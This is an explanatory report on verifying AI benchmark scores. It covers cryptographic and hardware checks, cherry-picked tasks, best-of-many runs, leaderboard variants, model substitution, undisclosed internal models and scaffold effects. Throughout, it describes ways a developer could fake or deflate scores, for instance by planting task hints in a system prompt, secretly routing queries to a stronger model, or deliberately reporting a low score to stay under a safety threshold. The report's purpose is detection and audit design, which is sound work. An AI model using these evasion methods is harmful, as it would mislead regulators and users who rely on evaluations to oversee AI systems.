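An auditor who is allowed to hold the model can check a run without an enclave by repeating the calculation. An exact comparison would fail because different GPUs round differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a fingerprint that tolerates small differences.

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 per token. TOPLOC samples one token in every 32 and takes its 128 largest activations, because rounding affects large numbers less. When Ong and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 2,048th token of a reply, the exponent (the part of a number that gives its rough size) matched in 99.2% of cases for the 64 largest activations and 91.5% for all 4,096.

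Storing each activation with its position would take 6 bytes. TOPLOC reduces this to 2 by fitting a polynomial that maps each position to its activation. If the two largest activations are 9 at position 2 and 7 at position 5, the polynomial 3x + 3 fits both modulo 11, because it gives 9 at position 2 and 18, which is 7 modulo 11, at position 5. The provider stores only the coefficients, 3 and 3. An auditor who repeats the calculation finds the largest activations at positions 2 and 5, puts those positions into the polynomial and gets 9 and 7. With a different model, the largest activations would be at other positions, and the polynomial would return unrelated numbers.

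The auditor accepts the fingerprint if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close. When Ong and colleagues repeated honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, at most 28 exponents differed. Using the wrong model changed at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but it only narrowly distinguishes 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight retraining or a minor change to the prompt is much harder to detect.

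Making the fingerprints adds 0.26 milliseconds per token, and the running example would need about 0.8 gigabytes of them, compared with 1.8 terabytes of FlashProve proofs. Checking is quick because the auditor can process the finished text in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on many strangers' computers, used TOPLOC to check the computers' work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. The project checked random batches, paid contributors for valid ones and penalised them for invalid ones.

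TOPLOC has a serious weakness for benchmarks because its fingerprints show only that the hidden model processed the text. A provider can write a reply with a cheap model, run it through the expensive one and store the resulting fingerprints, which will be genuine. The developer with 40 tasks could do the same with a solution written by a human expert. A separate check has to show that the hidden model generated the text, and *INTELLECT-2* includes such a check on the sampling.

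### Opening a random path

TOPLOC's auditor needs the weights, the prompt and the reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which the checker holds only a commitment to the weights. The provider runs the model, puts all the activations into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The checker then picks one number in the model's output at random, and the provider opens the weights and activations that produced it. The checker recalculates that number, picks one of its inputs at random, and repeats the check layer by layer until it reaches the prompt.

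An artificial neuron with weights 3, 4, 1 and 2 and inputs 2, 1, 5 and 4 outputs 23. A provider that claims 24 fails the check at this neuron. It could raise the third input from 5 to 6 to make the sum 24, but that input is the output of an earlier neuron, so the check would fail there instead. A random path back from this neuron goes through the altered input one time in four.

On Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the method is very fast compared with zkLLM:

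| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Time to verify | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

FlashProve has since made full proofs much faster than zkLLM's, so the advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

The main weakness is that one path can easily miss a small change. If a provider changes one value in a layer of N values, a random path has at most a 1/N chance of detecting it. For a layer with 4,096 values, the checker would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change, and the openings could take up to 42 gigabytes.

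Anchuri and colleagues argue that this matters little if the provider has simply swapped in another model, because the swap changes values throughout the calculation. They compared two versions of Llama-2-7B, one fine-tuned for chat, and found differences along every path they tested. They also tried to forge activations that would fit the real model's weights, and none of 3.5 million paths came close to passing. These attacks used prompts of at most 10 tokens, and the paper leaves security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

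The protocol also isn't zero-knowledge. Each path reveals roughly 3 megabytes of weights before compression, so about 4,500 random paths could expose more than half of a 14-gigabyte model. The protocol suits an open model run on someone else's servers better than a secret model.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) starts from a service that already runs the model on encrypted prompts. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions, arranged so they don't affect the rest of the text, and compares the model's output for them with a stored list of correct values. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, and with a 100-token prompt it would guess their positions correctly about once in 177,000 attempts. Rounding changed the output by at most 10.91 on the paper's scale, while one extra training step changed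 it by at least 471.

The method requires public weights and a trusted party to prepare the list. A provider can usually skip one ordinary token undetected, although this saves very little work. Pal and colleagues report that their other protocol, a variant with added noise, was about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge method on a single pass of Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Errors | What the checker must hold |
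|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | None in its own tests, but it accepts text that another model wrote | Weights, prompt and reply |
| Random path | Missed no substituted model in its tests; finds one altered value at most once in N paths | Weight commitment, prompt and reply |
| Hidden tokens | None in tests of altered models, but it can miss skipped tokens | A trusted list of correct outputs |

### Hardware or proofs

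Supporters of enclaves mainly argue that they are practical. Schnabl and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs of a model's calculations are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves, which can offer similar guarantees to anyone who trusts the hardware vendor. FlashProve has since narrowed that gap but is still far slower than ordinary processing. An enclave can also run the scaffold, the tools and the grader without anyone having to rewrite them as equations.

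With a proof, a reader doesn't have to trust a manufacturer, a cloud company or whoever has physical access to the servers. Anchuri and colleagues, who want a method that takes less computation, acknowledge that a full cryptographic proof checks every step and establishes exact correctness. A proof also doesn't depend on the keys in a chip staying secret. If the signing keys of a 2026 processor leak in 2030, anyone who has them can sign a false score and date it 2026. A 2026 entry in a public log would protect the genuine report, but readers should ignore any report without one.

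For the developer's 200 runs, the choices compare as follows:

| | Enclave | Proof of the model's calculations | TOPLOC with an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Under 5%, by Nvidia's figure | At least 250 H100-hours | Small, plus the auditor's rerun |
| Model tested | The ordinary one | Usually an integer copy | The ordinary one |
| Tools and tests | Covered if they run inside | Need their own proofs or a trusted machine | Not covered |
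| Whom readers trust | The chip maker, the code reviewers and whoever holds the machine | With secret tasks, an auditor, unless another proof hides them | The auditor |
| If the protection fails | False scores, and leaked weights and tasks | False scores or leaked weights, depending on the flaw | False scores |

Of these, only the enclave could handle the complete agent runs today, provided the model fits on the available hardware. It could also time the programs in the 10 speed-up tasks, although the machine's operator could slow them down. Tasks that need the live internet are harder, because a search query can reveal the task to the website that receives it.

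If the evaluator hosts the enclave, the developer risks exposing its weights, but if the developer hosts it, the party with physical access also has a reason to fake the score. The host can also switch the enclave off, so it could abandon a test that is going badly and start again. A public log entry made before the first run would at least show that a result is missing.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makes of enclave, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. A flaw in any one of them could expose the secrets, but this matters little for the developer in the running example, which owns both the weights and the tasks and could keep all the machines in its own building. It could run the 200 attempts once on AMD processors and once on Intel processors and publish both scores. The scores would differ somewhat by chance, but a forger would have to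 defeat both manufacturers' protections to fake both. The two machines would probably still share one weak point, since both would use Nvidia GPUs.

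## Cherry-picked tasks and selective reporting

A developer can still publish a misleading score after dating its commitment properly, running its test in an enclave and proving that every token was computed correctly. These methods provide no evidence about the tasks and runs that the developer left out.

### Tasks chosen after a private trial

Suppose the developer has 100 candidate tasks, and its model solves 40 of them in a private trial. The developer puts 30 solved tasks and 10 unsolved ones into the manifest, publishes the hash and runs the official test two days later. The model solves the same 30 again, for a score of 75%. The developer published the hash before the official run but after the trial, and nobody outside the company knows that the trial took place. A developer that wanted to stay under a safety threshold could pick 10 solved tasks and 30 unsolved ones, and report 25%.

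A random draw of 40 of these 100 tasks would include 30 or more solved ones about once in 200 million tries. Outsiders can't calculate this because they don't know about the other 60 tasks.

The trick works only if the model tends to solve the same tasks each time. If it had a 40% chance on every task, a trial run wouldn't help predict which tasks it would solve in the official run, and the chosen set would still average 40%. Most benchmarks fall between complete consistency and pure chance. Suppose the 100 candidates had roughly the same mix as the running example, with 35 tasks that the model always solves, 15 that it never solves and 50 that it solves 54% of the time. Without cherry-picking, the expected score would be 62%. If the developer ran each candidate once and committed to 40 of those that passed, the official score would average about 80%. With five trial runs per candidate, it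 could reach about 94%.

The clearest sign of cherry-picking is a lower score on new tasks. If a model solved 30 of the original 40 tasks but solves only 16 of another 40 written to the same published description, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the new tasks may be harder. The developer can avoid suspicion by letting outside authors choose the tasks or by drawing them at random from a pool. Readers then have to trust whoever supplied the tasks or the pool.

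### The best of several runs

A developer with a fair task set can instead repeat the test and publish the highest score. If a model has a 40% chance on each of 40 tasks, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 40) = 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points.

The highest of 10 independent scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. That is about 12 points, so the developer could expect to report 52% for a model whose true rate is 40%.

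| Runs to choose from | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points |
| 5 | 9 points |
| 10 | 12 points |
| 20 | 14 points |
| 50 | 17 points |

Publishing only the best of several tests inflates the score most when the model has the same chance of solving every task. A model that always solves the same 16 tasks scores 40% every time, so repeating the test doesn't help it. In the running example, half the tasks give the same result every time and the score averages five runs per task, so publishing the best of ten complete tests would add only about 4 points.

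A lucky score usually falls when someone repeats the test. To keep developers from selecting a lucky run, the manifest can fix the number of runs and take the random seeds from a beacon value that appears after the timestamp. The developer then can't use private runs to predict which official run will be lucky, and a second or third official test would show up in the public register. The developer can still try many versions of the model in private and commit to the one that did best.

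### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, and a 100-point lead means a model beats the other about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used several sources covering 2 million contests and found that companies could test unreleased variants under false names and publish only the score they liked. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, plus another 16 from Meta on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

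Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they used this access to submit two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

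The size of the advantage is disputed. In the paper's summary, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in its main text, 20 variants raise it by about 50. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the 100-point figure came from a simulation that took the highest of several random numbers whose spread the researchers had chosen. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap.

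A separate technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives a formula in which the gain from luck is proportional to √(log M / n), where M is the number of variants and n is the number of votes for each. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a win rate of 50% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the best of 50 results would be about 2 percentage points too high, or about 14 points on the leaderboard's scale. By the same formula, luck has nearly nine times as much effect on a test with 40 tasks as on one with 3,000 votes, so Arena's defence doesn't apply to a small private benchmark.

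The same reply distinguishes luck from real differences between variants and argues that a benchmark should help a company find its best model. This is reasonable if the winning variant is better in general, but it may only be better at winning votes. The software developer Simon Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on the leaderboard. A company that tests 27 variants can select for such traits unintentionally, and collecting more votes won't correct for this.

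Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. If a model is already public, the company can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.

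The developer with 40 tasks could copy the rule about fresh votes by running its best variant once more on new tasks and publishing only the second score. This removes the luck, but if the new tasks resemble the old ones, a variant that merely suits their style will do well again. The developer should therefore also report how many variants it tried, though readers have to trust that number.

### Unreported sets, dropped tasks and familiar tasks

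A developer with several benchmarks can report the ones on which its model did well and never register the others. One sign of this is that the developer leaves out a benchmark it reported for its previous model. If the developer promised in the register to run the same benchmarks for every release, any omission would visibly break that promise.

Dropping tasks after the test has started is easier to catch if the manifest states the total number of tasks. Suppose the model solves 16 of 40 tasks and the developer withdraws 4 unsolved ones as defective. The reported score rises from 40% to 44%. Readers who know that 4 tasks are missing can calculate that the full score would be between 40%, if the model failed all 4, and 50%, if it solved them all. As with unopened commitments, they should assume whichever figure is worse for the developer's claim. The range is wide because the benchmark is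 small, and it doesn't account for tasks that the developer removed before publishing the manifest.

The remaining route is to train the model on the tasks. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn from a model's answers if the model may have trained on the same questions. On those questions, a model that has only memorised 40 answers looks the same as one that can do the work. Talwar proves that, trivial cases aside, the answers reveal the model's real accuracy only if a small number of questions make up most of what the model will face in use. A transit company's chatbot comes close to meeting this condition. So many customers ask for the price of a monthly pass that the question belongs in the test even if the answer was in the training data. AI research seems far from meeting it, since researchers seldom need to solve the exact same problem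 twice.

For some problems, an evaluator can detect memorised answers by asking the model additional questions. Suppose a program should multiply numbers by 7 but may have memorised the answer for 12. The evaluator picks a random number, say 5,381, and asks for 7 times 5,381 and 7 times 5,393. The correct answers are 37,667 and 37,751, and their difference is 84, which is 7 times 12. A program that had memorised only "84" would fail. Research tasks rarely have this structure, but an auditor could change the data in a few of them and see whether the model still succeeds.

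Fresh tasks are a more general test. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a set of new school mathematics problems modelled on a well-known public set. Accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems for some families of models. The remedy is to commit to the model's weights before anyone writes the tasks. The model may still have trained on similar material. This is hard to rule out because, as Karamuk and colleagues point out, the usual checks search the training data for shared runs of words and can miss rephrased copies of a test question.

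### Sealing, freezing and standardising together

Cruz and Aji propose an annual examination for language models, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. It combines several safeguards because each leaves a gap alone. If organisers keep the tasks secret but let each company run its own test, a company can choose the prompts and settings that raise its model's score. If organisers run the tests themselves but use public tasks, the models may have trained on those tasks. Neither safeguard stops a company from testing many model variants on the tasks and reporting only the best one.

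The examination would run as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the input and output formats, the time and token budgets, the scoring method and the policy on repeated runs.
2. Outside authors submit tasks. They may not enter a model in the same round. Even the *types* of task stay secret, so that companies can't prepare for a particular one.
3. A small committee selects the tasks, puts them in an encrypted archive and publishes the archive's hash.
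4. Each company hands over one model, or commits to one version of its online service, before it sees any task.
5. The organisers run every entry with the same software. If they find a scoring error, they disclose it, correct it and rerun all the entries.
6. They publish the results, followed by the tasks and the code.

The organisers should also publish a salted hash of the unencrypted tasks, because encryption alone doesn't always bind them to one set of tasks. The second batch of First Proof already followed part of this plan by keeping its problems private and testing centrally.

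For the running example, the main benefit is that a company gets one attempt with one model on tasks it neither chose nor saw. Cruz and Aji accept that companies can still try many variants on their own tests beforehand. They also give lower status to results from models that stay on a company's servers, because the company could secretly change a version it had promised to freeze. A small set of tasks may happen to suit one model, and the proposal depends on organisers who keep secrets and have no stake in the outcome. Cruz and Aji haven't yet run a pilot.

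The plan requires outsiders to write the tasks and publish them afterwards. A developer whose benchmark consists of its own confidential research can't accept either condition.

### Drawing the tasks from a committed pool

Such a developer can still give up the choice of tasks by committing to *every* piece of work from a certain period and letting a random value that appears later select the 40. Suppose the benchmark should represent engineers' changes to the company's training code, and they will make 400 changes in October (an invented number).

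1. In September, the developer publishes the rule for eligibility, such as "every change merged into the training code between 1 and 31 October". It also publishes the commitment to the model's weights.
2. During October, each change gets a serial number as it happens, and an append-only log records it.
3. On 1 November, the developer puts all 400 items into a Merkle tree. It publishes the root, the number 400 and the exact future beacon round that will decide the draw, and timestamps all three.
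4. When the beacon value appears, anyone can hash it together with 1, then with 2, and so on. The remainder after dividing each hash by 400 picks an item, and repeats don't count. The first 40 different items become the benchmark.
5. The developer turns these items into tasks under rules that it committed to in September, runs the model and reports on all 40. An item that it can't turn into a task counts against the developer's claim.
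6. An auditor opens the 40 items through the tree and compares them with the tasks.

The order of the steps prevents several kinds of cheating. The developer gains nothing by privately testing the model on the pool, because it can't pick the tasks afterwards. The model can't have trained on the work, because the developer froze its weights before the work existed. However, the model is at least a month old when the test starts, so a developer in a hurry might prefer a pool covering one week.

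In the system that Karamuk and colleagues designed, independently run servers record when the commitment arrived, fetch the beacon value, compute the selection and sign a receipt, without seeing the contents of any item that the developer keeps closed. The beacon must also allow only one valid value per round, because anyone who could produce a second one could choose between two selections.

A fair draw removes the bias, but the score still varies by chance. If the model could solve 160 of the 400 items, its score on 40 drawn at random would average 40%, with a standard error of 7.4 points. A developer that committed to ten differently ordered lists of the same pool, and later opened the one whose draw gave the highest score, would gain about 11 points on average. The register therefore has to show a single commitment for each pool.

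Election officials use the same order of steps to check vote counts. As of 2022, the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 434-261-116* required counties auditing a sample of ballots to submit a ballot manifest, which lists their ballots, by the sixth day after the election. On the seventh day, officials held a public meeting to set the random seed used to select ballots for checking. Colorado officials roll 20 ten-sided dice in public, one for each digit of the seed, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

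The 2020 version of the Washington Administrative Code also required some counties to check that the number of electronic vote records matched the number of ballots in the manifest before hashing the file of records. The developer's pool needs a similar check for missing items. An auditor could compare the 400 entries with the serial numbers in the version-control system, or with the company's records of who worked on what.

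### Who decides what is eligible

Drawing tasks at random from a pool protects against cherry-picking from that pool, but people can still choose which tasks go into it. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it measured how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

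METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for ten programmers who had also taken part in an earlier study, with a plausible range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For 47 new participants, the estimated cut was 4%. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because participants left out the tasks that would have gained most from AI. Random assignment worked as planned, but it couldn't correct for this earlier selection. Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

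They did not mean to deceive anyone, and people can filter tasks even less deliberately than they did. A programmer from METR's first study explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he left out large, open-ended work partly because neat, well-defined tasks were easier to describe. An AI company that turns its own work into a benchmark will be tempted to do the same, because neat tasks are also easier to grade.

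Suppose the developer's rule admits only "well-defined changes with automated tests". Of the 400 changes in October, 150 qualify, and the model can solve 90 of those. The draw will produce a score of around 60%, although the model can solve only 40% of all 400 changes. Every hash and receipt will still be valid. The score is accurate if the developer describes it as a score on well-defined changes with automated tests rather than on "AI research".

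The developer can make the rule easier to judge by publishing it in plain text, with the number of items that each condition excludes. It can also commit to the 250 excluded items in a second tree and use the beacon to pick 20 of them for an auditor to inspect. If the developer had wrongly excluded a tenth of the 250, the auditor would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one wrongly excluded item. The auditor could also describe how the excluded items differ from the rest.

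Even if the rule admits every task, the sample depends on what the staff chose to work on. Some of METR's participants said that once they had AI agents, they shifted towards the kinds of task that AI does well. If the company's engineers already use the model or its predecessor, October's tasks will favour the model's strengths before anyone writes a rule.

### What a score on hidden tasks can tell readers

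South and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum". A proof that a hidden model scored 62% on 40 hidden tasks would be equally valid if the tasks were school arithmetic. They also offer some replies to this objection, which give the score some meaning but less than a developer might want to claim.

An evaluator can compare successive models on the same hashed tasks. Talwar cites image-recognition research in which models did noticeably worse on new pictures than on the old benchmark but stayed in largely the same order. A flawed set may therefore still rank models correctly, but it doesn't always. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on a popular set of school mathematics problems, but that Llama made eight times as many as Claude once researchers removed the faulty problems.

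Task selection can distort a comparison between two models as badly as it can distort a single score. Suppose an old and a new model each solve 40 of 100 candidate tasks, with only 20 in common. A developer that has tried both models could commit to 10 tasks that both solve, 20 that only the new one solves and 10 that neither solves. The new model would score 75% and the old one 25%, although they are equally good on the full 100. The comparison is much stronger if the developer committed to the tasks before training the new model, because it couldn't yet know which ones the new model would solve. It could still have trained the new model to do well on them.

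Running a few open models on the hidden tasks would help more. Readers can try those models themselves, so a score of 15% for a familiar one gives them a rough idea of the difficulty. South and colleagues also suggest that a company or regulator could maintain one private benchmark for everyone's models. This would give readers many such reference points, and developers would no longer choose the tasks.

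The developer could also prove facts about the tasks, with each proof tied to the same hash. For example, it could prove that every reference solution passes its tests, or that the original changes had a median length of 300 lines. These facts would rule out some worthless benchmarks, but a program can't compute whether a task is interesting or typical of research. If the developer proves that its engineers logged a median of six hours per task, readers still have to trust the engineers' time sheets.

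An auditor who reads the tasks can report how long a skilled person would need, which parts of research the tasks cover, and how many of them are trivial. The auditor should publish this description before the model's score is known, so that the score doesn't influence how hard the tasks seem. With the description and a fixed hash, readers can interpret a claim like "62% on these 40 tasks", and developers can repeat the test on later models. The claim "The model can do 62% of our research" also requires a task pool that represents the research. To believe that it does, readers have to accept the developer's definition of "eligible" or the auditor's opinion of that definition.

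## Substituted models, weak scaffolds and faulty graders

A score on well-chosen tasks can still mislead readers if they attribute it to the wrong model, if a poor scaffold held the model back, or if the grader made mistakes. A commitment fixes the model, scaffold and grader in advance, and a proof shows that the developer used them, but neither is evidence that they were good choices.

### Tested, served and internal models

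On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company uses both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic told Axios it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

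One company can therefore have three models that a reader may confuse:

| Model | Who cares about it most | What ties it to the score |
|---|---|---|
| The one the developer tested | Anyone comparing published scores | The weight commitment, with a proof or an attestation |
| The one that answers customers | Buyers | Proofs that ordinary replies match the same commitment |
| The strongest one inside the company | Officials worried about AI that speeds up AI research | Nothing in the scheme |

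The tested and served models can differ even when the developer is open about it. Anthropic's Fable 5 uses classifiers, which are programs that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far ahead of both. Unlike a history score, a cybersecurity score for "Fable 5" mostly reflects the weights of Opus 4.8.

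An outside evaluator may also receive a model version that customers never see. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model and to a version that OpenAI called "railfree", presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. A manifest should have a separate weight commitment for each version, and the developer should report each version's scores separately.

### Matching the served model to the tested one

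The developer in the running example could connect its 62% score to its product in four steps:

1. It publishes the weight commitment, C_W, before the test.
2. It proves the score against C_W.
3. When it releases the product, it announces that the product runs on the weights behind C_W, and lists any other model that may answer instead.
4. Customers check proofs of ordinary replies against C_W.

With FlashProve, the customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment and then one proof per request, according to Help Net Security. Infobae lists this kind of matching among four uses Anthropic suggests for the system. Another is supporting regulators who require companies to serve only approved models.

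The fourth step works only if the provider can't tell which replies someone will check. A provider that recognised an auditor's account could send the auditor's questions to the tested model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Auditors should use ordinary accounts, ask ordinary questions and demand the proof only after the reply arrives, as in the challenge procedure that South and colleagues proposed.

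Developers may have their own reasons to offer such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the page for a research meeting on verification, points out that the proofs would also help a company detect an insider who had tampered with its model. But UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch article, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. Ticong adds that Anthropic labels the code an unmaintained research artifact.

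FlashProve's commitment identifies the integer copy of the model, so if the developer serves the ordinary version, no proof connects it to the integer copy.

Song tries to avoid this by committing to the model as the provider actually runs it, including the weights in their deployed number format, the hidden prompts, and the sampling and stopping rules. The commitment is meant to expose a provider that compresses the weights, skips layers, drops earlier turns of a conversation, lowers the reasoning effort or returns a cached answer to a similar question. But a commitment that covers more also changes more often. If a company revised its system prompt every week, its identifier would change each time, and the 62% would belong to an old one. The developer can publish one commitment for the weights and another for everything else, so that readers can see which has changed.

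Until providers offer proofs, outsiders can only look for statistical traces of a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any sampling temperature (which controls how random its choices are). The researchers tried it on 26 honest services running two open models, and on services that mixed in a substitute. When the substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged an honest service up to 6.9% of the time, so an auditor checking all 26 could expect up to about two false positives.

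The method needs the advertised model's probabilities, which outsiders can calculate for an open model but not for a secret one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors of hosted models usually see only the public interface and do not control the prompts, sampling or logs. It also warns that tests based on a model's style or behaviour are not very robust against realistic substitutions.

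In principle, the company can close this gap by committing to more details and backing them with proofs or an enclave that attests to every reply. This doesn't help with the strongest model inside the company.

### The strongest model inside the company

A proof of the 62% score shows that the developer knows one set of weights that achieves it, but doesn't rule out the developer having others. A company could commit to last year's model and give valid proofs that this model scored low and produced every customer's reply, while using a much stronger model for its own research.

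No cryptographic method can prove that a developer doesn't have another model stored somewhere. The nearest substitute would be to account for all the developer's computing power and show that none was left over for another model. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100,000 GPUs and an auditor can trace 97% of their time over a year to declared work. The remaining 3% is about 26 million GPU-hours, which the developer could use to train a separate model or to improve the committed one with further training. It could also rent machines that the auditor doesn't know about.

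An auditor with access can do better by finding out which models the staff use. A strong internal model leaves traces in login records, usage logs and computing budgets, and hiding it would require many employees to stay silent. The auditor needs to examine these records directly, because the company could omit a model from any documents it selects. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a non-public supplement with an internal review, some results of the company's monitoring for faster research, and the questions from its staff survey. Reviewing such material can improve a judgement about known models, but does not involve searching for unknown ones.

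The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the disclosures moderately reassuring, assuming the company hadn't silently left out the worst. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) says that Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so staff could use a model finished just after one report for up to six months before the next report mentions it.

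A developer making a safety claim should therefore state the claim's scope in writing. A proof can support "The model behind C_W scored 62%", but "No model we have scores above 62%" depends on the developer's honesty or on an auditor who has checked its models.

### Tuned copies, hidden prompts and human help

A developer can make the tested model look better than the product by training a copy on tasks like those in the test. If the developer then serves customers the original, its replies won't match the commitment to the copy. But the commitment must cover everything that affects the calculation. Developers often adjust a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights loaded alongside the main ones. If the hash covers only the main file, the developer can load an adapter for the test and remove it for customers without changing the hash. A proof of the full calculation would detect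 the adapter.

If the scaffold is secret, readers also can't tell whether its system prompt contains hints for the tasks. The manifest contains a hash of the scaffold, including the system prompt, so the developer can't add hints after the first run, but it could have put them there beforehand. Even a 2,000-token limit leaves 50 tokens for each of the 40 tasks, enough for "The loss spikes because the data loader repeats the last batch. Fix the shuffle first."

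The remedy is to commit to the scaffold before anyone knows the tasks. If a random draw then selects the tasks from a pool, the prompt can contain only general advice. An auditor can read the prompt and judge whether the advice suits research in general or the narrow type of work in the pool.

The scaffold can also call another model. A tool called "search" might send the question to a stronger internal model and return its answer, and the model being tested would get the credit. UA.News mentions a simpler version, in which a company covertly uses a more expensive model to improve its results. The manifest should list every model the scaffold can call, with a weight commitment for each.

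A person can also help the model by typing a suggestion that the transcript records as a tool's output. Running the tools on an auditor's machine prevents this during the test, but it doesn't prevent earlier help, such as an engineer spending a month writing notes for the scaffold. Such notes may be legitimate, since customers' engineers write them too, but the developer should state how much work went into the scaffold.

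### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 show how much a scaffold can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number human players needed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives results for the same model with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it grows too long (compaction).

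| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat the same model at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. If each published score had carried a hash of its scaffold, the mismatch would have been easy to spot.

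OpenAI objected to the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes two features that held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

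ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard harness, because comparisons are fairer when every company's model gets the same simple interface. The adapter shows what a customer could get from one company's product. ARC Prize now reports both, with labels.

A developer that wanted a *low* score could exploit this disagreement. In early July 2026, it could have committed to the official harness of a respected benchmark, run GPT-5.6 Sol, and proved a score of 7.8%. Nobody could have accused the developer of building a weak scaffold, because an independent nonprofit had built the harness. The commitment would have shown exactly which scaffold the developer used, but most readers would not have known that two settings changed the score so much.

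Scaffolds also change for legitimate reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of results on a set of programming problems, reports that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. One model's January score and another's March score may therefore differ because of the upgrade, unless Epoch reran the first model afterward.

### Committing to several scaffolds and budgets

One scaffold and one budget give a single point, and readers can't tell whether the model was near its limit. The developer can commit to several of each and promise to publish every result. For the 40 tasks, the results might look like this (invented figures):

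| Tokens per run | Basic scaffold | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with saved notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 18% | 24% | 26% |
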